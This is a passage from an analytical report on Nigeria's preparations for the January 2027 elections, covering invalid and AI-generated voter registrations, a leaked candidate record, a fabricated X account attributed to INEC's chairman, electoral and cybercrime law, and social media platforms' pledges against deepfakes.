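Amupitan also said the BVAS would prevent multiple voting because every voter has to appear in person. If the device works and officers use it properly, a generated face with no fingerprints won't help an impostor vote, unless the picture was made to resemble a real accomplice. This is a good answer to the fear that 331,608 invented people would vote.

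Invented names on the register make a polling unit look larger than it is, which could help someone forge a result. If a unit has 300 real voters and 100 invented ones, a claimed 380 votes would pass a check against the register. Comparing the claimed votes with the number of accredited voters should still expose the false figure once Form EC8A is public. An average of fewer than two invalid records per polling unit does not rule out large numbers in some units, because most of the records could have been in a few wards.

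Amupitan said most of the duplicates, strange pictures and unusual names on social media came from records made between 2011 and 2023, before the recent registration. INEC had announced a nationwide exercise in February to update voters' biometrics, then postponed it until after the 2027 elections because people objected that it was too close to the vote.

On 9 November the commission decided to remove the obvious cases from the old records. By 1 December it had identified about 2.4 million invalid names, allAfrica reported. Removing them would reduce the register from 103 million to about 100 million. That is more than 100,000 names a day, so staff are unlikely to have contacted everyone concerned. Removing a true duplicate does no harm if the voter's other record survives. But if 1% of the removals were wrong, 24,000 people would be unable to vote unless they were restored to the register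 within about a month after 15 December.

Ezekwesili's demand for an outside investigation is reasonable, since INEC is judging its own staff and software. A citizens' team that edited the register would create new risks, because its members would need access to personal data and could delete voters too. Outsiders could instead audit a random sample of 1,500 names from the final register. If they confirmed that all 1,500 people existed, invented entries would probably make up less than 0.2% of the register, or 200,000 names. A second sample, from the deleted records, would show how often INEC had removed a genuine voter.

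### The leaked candidate record

The fake registrations and the June leak both resulted from misuse of a valid staff login. In the June leak, someone published information from one political candidate's voter record during party primaries in the Federal Capital Territory. Nairametrics' *INEC probes alleged leak of voter data from CVR System* reports INEC's preliminary finding that a person with valid credentials had opened the record, that its contents had been "released without authority", and that nobody had hacked the database.

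INEC said it had identified the user account from its audit trail, the log of who opened which record, and that the staff involved were co-operating. The Department of State Services, Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency, began a separate investigation. INEC also said the data of more than 90 million other voters remained secure.

The log supports INEC's account of one leak, if nobody could have altered it. It is weaker evidence for the wider assurance, because a system that lets one officer open a record for the wrong reason may let others do the same. Identifying the account that opened the record also doesn't prove who was using it, because officers may share passwords or someone may have stolen one.

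INEC had seen this weakness before. In October 2022 its previous chairman, Mahmood Yakubu, said field officers had made fictitious registrations with an access code tied to a staff member's e-mail address, according to AIT's *INEC investigates staff over fictitious voter registration* (2022). TheCable reported that INEC had linked 23 officials to the registrations. Four years later there were 54 suspects. The logs help INEC find suspects afterwards, but the threat of being found has not stopped the practice.

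A leaked record can also make a later fake more convincing. A forged statement that quotes a candidate's real date of birth or polling unit looks as if it came from inside INEC.

### The X account said to be Amupitan's

Leaked personal details also featured in a dispute over INEC's chairman, Amupitan. On 10 April 2026, screenshots circulated of a reply on X that said "Victory is sure", apparently from an account in his name. People who shared the screenshots linked the account to his e-mail address, phone number and bank verification number, an ID that Nigerian banks give each customer. If he had written the reply, it would have cast doubt on the neutrality of the person who will declare the next president.

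INEC said Amupitan had no personal X account and that its forensic investigation had proved the reply was fabricated. CityPost's *Fake X Account Scandal* sets out the commission's evidence, which varies in strength.

| INEC's finding | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The reply carried a time 13 minutes before the post it answered | An error in the screenshot or in how someone read the time |
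| The reply was not in the live thread | The owner deleted it, or locking the account hid it |
| The Internet Archive had no record of the account | The archive saves only a small part of X |
| The handle had no verifiable activity before April 2026 | The account had used another handle |
| Someone renamed and locked the account, and labelled it a parody, on the day the screenshots spread | An impersonator or a real owner could have done this |
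| Account recovery tests found no link to Amupitan | The owner had changed the contact details |

The 13-minute gap is the best evidence, because nobody can reply to a post that does not exist yet, and a time zone difference would not produce a 13-minute gap. But it is stronger evidence against the screenshot than it is evidence that the account never posted the reply. X also encodes the creation time in each post's ID number, so anyone with a link to the alleged reply could check INEC's finding without relying on a picture.

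INEC accepted that some of the phone numbers and e-mail addresses were Amupitan's, but said no technical evidence connected them to the account. This is plausible, because an old data breach can link a phone number to him without showing that he used it to open an account on X.

The findings make impersonation the more likely explanation, but they do not establish INEC's further claim that somebody had probably used AI. Without AI, anyone can change the words and times on a web page in a browser and take a screenshot. CityPost also reports that INEC found fake Facebook and Instagram accounts in Amupitan's name and saw signs of a co-ordinated effort, though several impostors may have acted independently.

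INEC investigated an accusation against its own chairman, which gave his critics an obvious reason to doubt its findings. X's records of the account's opening date, earlier names and contact details would be much better evidence. INEC has referred the case to law enforcement, who could ask X for them. An outside examiner could then publish the findings with private details removed.

### The AI Division and the unfinished policy

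On 6 October, the Nigerian news site Prompt News reported that INEC had created an AI Division to strengthen verification and detect electoral fraud and deepfakes. By 25 November, the division's job also included countering falsehoods about the election, according to *INEC sets up AI unit to combat election misinformation* (Suleiman, 2026).

Detecting fraud and countering misinformation are different jobs. Staff looking for invented voters need access to the register and to the logs of who created each record. Staff dealing with a cloned voice need recordings of the real speaker, people who understand the language and a quick way to reach broadcasters. One unit could do both jobs, but success at one would be weak evidence that it could do the other.

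INEC has said much more about the division's purpose than about its performance. A useful account would include the division's staff numbers, tools and place in the chain of command, as well as how many suspicious items it has handled and how often its verdicts were right. ABIS is not evidence of the division's performance, because INEC was using it years before the division existed.

The AI policy is less advanced. allAfrica reported that Haruna said on 11 November that INEC was finalising a draft and would share it with the media "very soon". He argued that AI is changing so quickly that even the most advanced countries lack specific policies. But INEC can decide how its own staff may use AI without another country's model. The policy should at least specify who makes the final decision when software flags a voter, how that voter can appeal, and whether staff may upload recordings or personal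 data to an outside company's detector.

| Measure | What INEC has announced | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| ABIS | It detects duplicate and irregular registrations | INEC confirmed about 97% of its flags, but later found 113,886 more invalid records |
| Removal of AI-made photographs | INEC has taken them down | People can check the final register after 15 December |
| Stronger registration controls | Better biometric capture and verification | None yet, because registration closed in July |
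| AI Division | It will help detect fraud and deepfakes | No test results appear to be public |
| AI policy | A draft exists | Outsiders cannot assess it until INEC publishes it |

The 97% figure comes from INEC's own review, so it measures how often staff agreed with the software. An outside audit could find a different rate.

### What INEC should have ready before the vote

INEC should publish one list of its official accounts, including those of its state offices, and link to the list from every account. The list should also name senior officials who have no personal account. If INEC had stated there before April that Amupitan was not on X, journalists could have checked the screenshots against the list at once. Each account should require a second login step, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in, and at least two people should approve any post about a result. INEC should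 tell broadcasters in advance which number to call if someone takes over an account on election night.

INEC should publish every correction on a single web page, including corrections of its own mistakes, with the time, the false claim, the evidence and any later changes. Since early October, news reports have put the voter register at 110 million, 103 million and 100 million. The Sun attributed the last figure to the removal of 1.6 million records, but on 1 December Amupitan attributed it to the separate removal of 2.4 million old records. A dated table on INEC's website would have shown which total was current, and INEC could have used it to correct "268" to "268,000" within the hour.

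The page needs a plain copy that loads on a slow connection, and INEC should send the same text to radio stations and fact-checkers. If the website fails on 16 January, they will still have the correction and can confirm it with a named official by phone.

**Staff access.** Registration has closed, but officials can still open voters' records, and thousands of other people will soon handle results. INEC should cancel logins that are no longer needed and require a second person to approve changes to the register. When registration reopens, INEC should check for unusual patterns every day. If one person in 200 needs special registration, an officer who has registered 400 people should have about two such cases. INEC should call an officer who has 40 that same evening, long before the names reach a public list.

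**Outside review.** INEC should choose outside reviewers before the next dispute, because any it appoints during one will look hand-picked. A small group of statisticians, computer security specialists and observers acceptable to the main parties could examine access logs and samples of deleted voters under a confidentiality agreement. They should be free to publish their conclusions without INEC's approval. They would not have time to audit the whole register before January, but they could check a sample of the 2.4 million removals in the weeks after 15 December, early enough for INEC to restore voters removed by mistake.

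## Using the law and platform rules

A public correction doesn't remove a fake or punish its maker. Someone who wants either can report the item to the platform, complain to INEC or the police, or sue. Only a report to the platform is likely to get anything removed before people vote.

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | What someone has to show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the platform | The company's staff or software | Hours or days, with no guarantee | The post breaks the company's rules | Copies survive on other apps |
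| Complaint to INEC | INEC officials | One day for the fake mock-election total, three for Kuroko | The official record differs | INEC can deny a claim but can't delete a post |
| Complaint to the police | The police | Unpredictable | Grounds to suspect an offence | Officers may arrest the wrong person, or a critic |
| Prosecution | A magistrate or High Court judge | Months or years | Who did it and, usually, that they knew it was false | The maker is anonymous or abroad |
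| Civil claim | A judge | About 20 months in one recent case, before the appeal | The defendant published something damaging about the claimant | The claimant doesn't know whom to sue |

A report to a platform works better if it gives the moderator something to check instead of only saying that a video is fake. For example, it could say, "This video shows an official declaring a winner at 7 p.m., but INEC's website showed collation still under way at 9 p.m.," and link to INEC's page. Anyone who also wants a prosecution should save the evidence before reporting, because a successful report takes the post out of view. They should also ask the police to have the company keep the account's records.

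### Offences in the Electoral Act 2026

Part VII of Nigeria's Electoral Act 2026, sections 118 to 133, lists the electoral offences. None mentions AI, but many would cover an AI-made fake because they punish forging or publishing something, whatever tool the person used. The table also includes section 100, a campaign rule from an earlier part of the Act.

| Section | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
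| 119(1) | Forging a result form | Up to two years in prison |
| 119(2) | Printing a result form, or something that could pass for one, without authority | A fine of up to 75 million naira, at least 10 years in prison, or both |
| 124(3) | A party or its agent conspiring to make a false declaration of a result | Up to 2 million naira, 12 months, or both |
| 124(4) | Announcing or publishing a result known to be false, or one that differs from the signed certificate of return | Four years |
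| 124(6) | Giving the news media a certificate of return known to be false | Three years |
| 127(b) | Publishing a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn | Up to 200,000 naira, six months, or both |
| 127(c) | Publishing a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct to influence the election | Up to 200,000 naira, six months, or both |
| 132(c) | Preventing someone from voting freely by a "fraudulent device or contrivance" | 2 million naira or three years |
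| 100 | Circulating material for or against a candidate on polling day or in the 24 hours before | For an individual, 3 to 5 million naira, six months, or both |

**False results.** Section 124(4) is the obvious charge against someone who invents a declaration of results. It applies to anyone, including people with no link to a party. The prosecution must prove that the person knew the result was false, so people who forward a fake in good faith are not guilty under that part of the subsection.

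The other part could apply to honest publishers. It covers a result "at variance with the signed certificate of return", the document INEC gives the winner. Taken literally, that wording applies even if the result is accurate and the publisher had no criminal intent. Premium Times' count of the 2023 forms from Obio/Akpor contradicted INEC's figures and may well have been more accurate. A count for one local government area might not conflict with a certificate that names the winner of a whole election, but a count that pointed to a different winner would. Few newsrooms will want to risk prosecution, even though courts usually interpret unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

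Forging a result form carries at most two years in prison, while printing a forged one can carry at least ten. Someone who creates a fake Form EC8A with an image generator and never prints it has arguably committed only the lesser offence, and a defence lawyer could argue that a picture on a phone is not a "result form". Prosecutors could avoid that argument by charging the person with publishing a false result.

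**False statements about candidates.** Section 127(b) fits a fake like the AI-made bulletin that showed an Irish candidate withdrawing. Recklessness is enough, so the prosecution doesn't need to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false. Under section 127(c), the prosecution must show that the publisher had no reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

The maximum fine for either offence is worth about $144. INEC's *Electoral Offences and Penalties* (2019) lists the penalty under the 2010 Act as 100,000 naira or six months in prison, so the fine has doubled in 16 years and the prison term has not changed. Neither offence covers a fake clip of a returning officer or INEC's chairman, since they are not candidates. Using AI to make a rally crowd look bigger probably falls outside both offences too, because it makes no claim about anyone's character or conduct.

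**False voting instructions.** Section 118(c) of the Act specifically covers false statements meant to stop people registering, but registration closed in July. For a forged INEC notice that a polling unit has moved, the best charge is probably section 132(c). The prosecution would have to show that the notice actually prevented or hindered somebody from voting.

Section 100 is much harsher and applies even to true statements. An ordinary supporter who posts "vote for my candidate" on polling day risks a fine at least 15 times the maximum for lying about a rival. The section covers "any print or electronic media whatsoever", which could include a WhatsApp status. Millions of people will probably break this rule on 16 January, so whoever enforces it will have to choose whom to charge.

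INEC's own lawyers, or lawyers it appoints, prosecute offences under the Act (section 148). This keeps the decision to prosecute away from the president's appointees in the police, but it gives INEC a conflict of interest when the alleged falsehood is about INEC. The commission will also be short of legal staff after the election, because it has to defend petitions against its results.

A petition is a poor remedy for a deepfake. Section 138 allows only two grounds: that corrupt practices or breaches of the Act made the election invalid, or that the winner did not get a majority of lawful votes. A tribunal can also reject a complaint about a breach if the breach did not substantially affect the result, and it is hard to show how many votes a clip changed. Okeke calculates that a case with two appeals can take up to 300 days. A presidential petition starts in the Court of Appeal, so it has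 only one appeal and the limit would be 240 days.

### Section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act

The police more often use the Cybercrimes Act of 2015, Nigeria's first broad law against computer fraud, identity theft and hacking. Section 24 originally also made it a crime to send messages that were "grossly offensive" or meant to cause "annoyance", as Nnochiri (2026) explains in *What is the cost of freedom of expression*.

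The court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled in 2022 that the section was arbitrary and repressive, according to Global Voices' *How censorship is limiting digital development in Nigeria* (2025). Nigeria amended the section in February 2024. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reproduces the new wording in *Journalists and media workers*. Apart from pornography, the section now covers messages that the sender knows are untrue and sends to cause "a breakdown of law and order" or put lives at risk. The maximum penalty is a fine of 7 million naira, three years in prison, or both, according to Nairametrics.

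A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the accused sent the message, that it was false, that the accused knew this, and that they meant to cause disorder or endanger life. However, the list of purposes ends with "or causing such message to be sent". Someone could read those words to mean that wanting the message to go out is enough, which would remove the need to prove an intention to cause disorder.

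Solomon Okedara, a digital rights lawyer in Lagos, called the amendment an improvement because charges now require more proof. But he said the authorities could still arrest people by claiming that a report had caused a breakdown of law and order. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reprinted his comments.

The prosecutions since then support his caution. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), an American press freedom group, counted at least 25 journalists prosecuted under the Act before the reform and five in the 21 months after it (*3 Nigerian journalists detained on cybercrime allegations, despite reform*, 2025). That is roughly three a year in both periods. Five is too few to establish a trend, and four of them were defendants in one case, but the figures give no sign that the reform reduced prosecutions.

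| Accused | Subject of the report or post | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agba Jalingo, 2019 | Alleged corruption by the governor of Cross River State | Acquitted |
| Four journalists, September 2024 | Alleged fraud involving the head of Guaranty Trust Bank | Freed in an out-of-court settlement after almost six months in jail |
| Fejiro Oliver, October 2025 | Alleged incompetence, theft and rigging by Delta State politicians | Granted bail, but still in custody when CPJ reported because he could not meet the terms |
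| Daniel Ojukwu, November 2026 | Reports from 2023 on a presidential aide | A court sent him to prison to await trial |

Columbia Journalism Review reported Jalingo's acquittal, and CPJ's *Precious Eze Chukwunonso* says prosecutors charged the four journalists under the amended wording. These cases mostly involved accusations against powerful people, and none involved a deepfake or a forged election result. The subjects of the reports may have thought them false, but they could have responded publicly or sued.

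Being jailed before trial can be a worse punishment than the sentence for some election lies. Without being convicted, the four journalists spent almost as long in custody as the maximum sentence for publishing a false statement about a candidate. Oliver's bail required a 15 million naira bond and two guarantors.

An arrest can also pressure a publisher into removing an article. In August 2025, police twice arrested Azuka Ogujiuba, a news publisher, for publishing a court injunction about a land dispute. She said they released her after friends intervened and she removed the article and wrote an apology.

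On 9 September 2026 Obiora Egwuatu, a Federal High Court judge in Abuja, said cyberstalking charges had become a "new oil well" for law enforcement agencies. A police prosecutor had opposed bail for a young man held over an opinion he posted on social media, arguing that such cases were rampant, Nnochiri reports. Egwuatu reminded the prosecutor that the offence was ordinarily bailable. In November Fidelis Mbah, deputy president of the Nigerian branch of the International Press Institute, said the law's vague wording let "anybody" exploit it, allAfrica reported.

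### Whether to use section 24 against election falsehoods

The case for using the amended section 24 rests on the most dangerous fakes. Olatunji Disu, the head of the police, warned in November that fabricated clips could provoke violence and that people could attack an election with false information without firing a gun, according to allAfrica. If someone cloned a governor's voice to announce that one ethnic group was burning another's homes, section 24 would describe that conduct fairly closely. The Electoral Act has no offence that clearly fits unless the clip stops somebody voting, and a fine of 200,000 naira would not deter a well-funded campaign.

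Section 24 adds little against false election results, though, because section 124(4) of the Electoral Act already carries four years in prison, one more than section 24, and doesn't require proof that the publisher wanted disorder.

The main objection is that police have to judge truth and intent during an election in which the president is a candidate. Earlier cases show how easily people in authority misjudge both. Bayo Onanuga, Tinubu's spokesman, said the activist VeryDarkMan should face the law over fake audio that someone else had added to his video. In Osun, an APC official urged the police to make scapegoats of people who shared unofficial results, but he did not produce any of the posts. If police had acted on either demand, the fake would still have been online and an innocent person might have been detained.

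The threat of prosecution also increases the liar's dividend, because a politician who claims a genuine recording is AI-made can report the people who share it to the police. A journalist may be confident that the recording is real and still be unwilling to risk weeks in custody proving it.

It is better to use the Electoral Act against false results and false claims about candidates, and to keep section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act for invented reports of violence where there is evidence that the sender knew they were false. Police could require that evidence before making an arrest, and a senior lawyer outside the police could approve each case. In January 2025 the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian rights group, challenged the amended section at the ECOWAS Court, arguing that it does not define "breakdown of law and order" and could be used to punish peaceful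 expression (Nairametrics, *SERAP asks ECOWAS Court to repeal Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act*, 2025).

### Civil claims, data protection and an AI law

A candidate can sue the maker of a deepfake for defamation. The candidate has to show that the maker published something damaging about them, and the maker can then try to prove that it was true. A judge can order the clip's removal before the trial, but the order binds only people the candidate can identify, so it will rarely cover those who forward the clip through a chain of WhatsApp groups.

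A court ruled on a civil suit over SERAP's statements about 20 months after the group made them. In September 2024 SERAP said that officials of the Department of State Services had unlawfully invaded its Abuja office. Two of the agency's officials sued, and on 5 May 2026 the court awarded them 100 million naira (about $72,000) and ordered SERAP to apologise publicly. SERAP has appealed. Anietie Ewang of Human Rights Watch argued in an article republished by allAfrica that the judgment could deter groups from reporting abuses by the state. Civil suits avoid arrest, but they favour people who can afford lawyers, and an award of this size could close a small newsroom.

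Someone whose face or voice is recognisable in a fake can also complain to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, because both are personal data under the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023. The Act is better suited to a leak of a candidate's registration record than to a deepfake by an unknown maker, because in a leak the commission at least knows which organisation held the data.

Nigerian regulators can put pressure on large companies, but their cases move too slowly for an election. The data protection commission's proceedings against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, ended through the courts in 2025, and a two-year privacy programme supported by Meta followed in June 2026, allAfrica reported. In a separate case, Meta lost its first appeal against a $220 million fine and was still negotiating with the consumer protection agency in September, according to Africa Intelligence's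 *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

In 2022, the National Information Technology Development Agency also issued a code of practice for online platforms. Under the code, platforms must act quickly when a user or an authorised government agency notifies them of unlawful content. This could speed up the removal of a forged election result. But other laws determine what is "unlawful", so an agency can use a vague offence such as section 24 to complain about many kinds of posts, and the platform may remove them without a judge having seen them.

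Members of the National Assembly have introduced several bills on AI since 2023. Even if one became law this month, it would do little for the January elections. The constitution forbids convicting anyone of an act that was not an offence at the time, and the police, courts and companies would have only weeks to learn the new rules. A later law could close gaps in the current rules, such as the uncertainty over whether a digital picture counts as a result form. It would work best if it defined offences by the deception and the harm, because a ban on AI content itself would cover campaign translations and jokes but miss falsehoods made without AI.

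### What the platforms have promised

TikTok has published the most detailed plans. On 16 November it announced an in-app Election Centre, developed with INEC, that offers voting information and DUBAWA videos on spotting manipulated content. According to allAfrica, it has also set up a Nigerian elections taskforce from its cybersecurity, misinformation and integrity teams, and promised to act against misleading AI-made content and false voting information. *2027 elections* (Precious, 2026) reports that TikTok trained more than 300 journalists with the Nigeria Union of Journalists, and also lists fact-checking partnerships and restrictions on political advertising.

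The Election Centre will help people who look for it, but someone watching a fake declaration may never open it. The taskforce matters more on election night, but allAfrica's account gives no target time for answering an urgent report. A party can also get around advertising restrictions by paying a popular user to post what looks like a personal opinion.

Meta, Google and Microsoft pledged in October to help INEC deal with false claims, according to Suleiman (2026) in *Meta, Google, Microsoft to support INEC in tackling false claims*. Microsoft made the most specific promise, which was to load INEC's final list of candidates into its systems to help restrict misleading AI-made images of them.

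That may stop a casual user of Microsoft's tools, but it will not affect someone who uses another company's generator or runs an open model on their own computer. The list also leaves out returning officers, INEC's chairman and ordinary crowds. If a candidate has a common name, a filter that works by name could refuse harmless requests about other people.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, which means the company can't search private groups for a known fake or add a fact-check to it. It limits how widely people can forward a message, but it sees the latest messages in a chat only if a user reports it, so a group member has to report a fake before WhatsApp can review it.

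X relies heavily on Community Notes, short corrections written by users. A note appears publicly only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This guards against one party using notes to discredit a true post. But agreement takes time, and in a bitter contest the two sides may never reach it. An INEC post with a link to the official form gives note writers a neutral source to cite.

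AI labels can mislead too, because a labelled video's message may still be true. A video without a label may be fake, or it may be old footage with a new caption, which needs no AI label.

There is little evidence of how well the companies perform in Nigeria. ThisDay's *TikTok Moves against Violative Content in Nigeria* (2026) covered the company's enforcement in July, but a count of removed videos would not show how many fakes TikTok missed or how long the removed ones had stayed online. Moldova is a warning because outside investigators were still finding suspect TikTok accounts there months after the 2025 election.

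INEC and the fact-checkers could collect better evidence themselves by logging the time of every urgent report and every reply. They could publish each company's median response time on 17 January, which would give the companies three weeks to improve before the governorship elections.

### The October forum's recommendations

Many of these issues came up at the AI and Democracy Forum in Abuja from 14 to 16 October. Yiaga Africa organised it with partners, and participants included INEC, CJID and the Dataphyte Foundation, a Nigerian data organisation. allAfrica lists the supporters as Microsoft, Google, TikTok, the philanthropies Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation, the International Foundation for Electoral Systems and Germany's development agency, GIZ.

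The forum's outcome document made these requests:

- **Platforms** should label AI-made political content, make political advertising more transparent, moderate better in Nigerian languages and respond quickly to impersonation.
- **INEC** should publish its rules for using AI and a protocol for handling result sheets, including how it resolves discrepancies. It should also allow independent audits of its technology before the election.
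- **Parties and candidates** should adopt an ethical code on AI.
- **Newsrooms** should set up digital forensics desks.

It also said that people should review software alerts about duplicate voters or odd results, and that these alerts should never trigger automatic deletion. INEC agreed to adopt human oversight as a binding principle and proposed an Electoral Information Integrity Coalition of media organisations, fact-checkers, civil society groups and telecommunications companies. ECOWAS and its network of electoral commissions committed to finishing shared guidelines on AI in West African elections.

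Three of the supporters run services covered by the recommendations. The published account doesn't suggest that they influenced the text, and the requests to platforms are sensible. But the document only urges companies to act, and the account mentions no deadlines, penalties or outside checks on them. The recommendations for INEC are more demanding and include published rules, audits and accountability for technology suppliers. A request that platforms publish their response times in Nigeria would have demanded more of the three supporters.

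The request about languages may be the most valuable. A company can label AI images without understanding Hausa, but it needs to understand Hausa to tell whether a voice note in the language is announcing a result, inciting a crowd or joking. The forum could have made compliance easier to check by asking how many Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin speakers each company will have on duty on election night.

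### Speed and free expression

Officials want fast removal with few formalities because a fake declaration can spread quickly. In a hypothetical case where its audience doubles every hour, a platform that removes it after two hours stops it at four times its first audience, and one that takes eight hours stops it at 256 times.

Fast decisions are also more often wrong, and a wrong removal on election night can hide genuine results. Party agents and observers share genuine figures from polling units hours before INEC declares anything. If platforms deleted every result that INEC had not declared, they would remove copies that could later expose fraud at collation. A label saying "INEC has not declared a winner", with a link to IReV, would do less damage to genuine figures. Platforms could then reserve immediate removal for plainly false and dangerous posts, such as a forged INEC notice changing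 the voting date.

Nigeria blocked Twitter, now X, for seven months from June 2021 after the company deleted a post by President Buhari. A similar block in January would stop INEC's corrections on the platform along with the fakes. The ECOWAS Court ruled in August 2026 that internet access is part of the right to free expression, allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) reported. The journalist Jide Oyekunle had brought the case against Nigeria. The ruling strengthens the legal argument against another block, but the same court condemned section 24 in 2022 and Nigeria didn't amend it until 2024, so a remedy may be slow.

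The risk of abuse is greatest when the person requesting a removal benefits from it. A presidential aide, a police commander or a governor seeking re-election should have to use the same reporting form as an opposition candidate. INEC is a better source of urgent requests about dates, procedures and declarations, because it holds the records that settle such questions, but it should not be able to demand that platforms remove criticism of it. Platforms could publish every request from a public body within a day, with the link, the reason and the decision, so that rivals and journalists could see whether the government was trying to remove forgeries or embarrassing facts.
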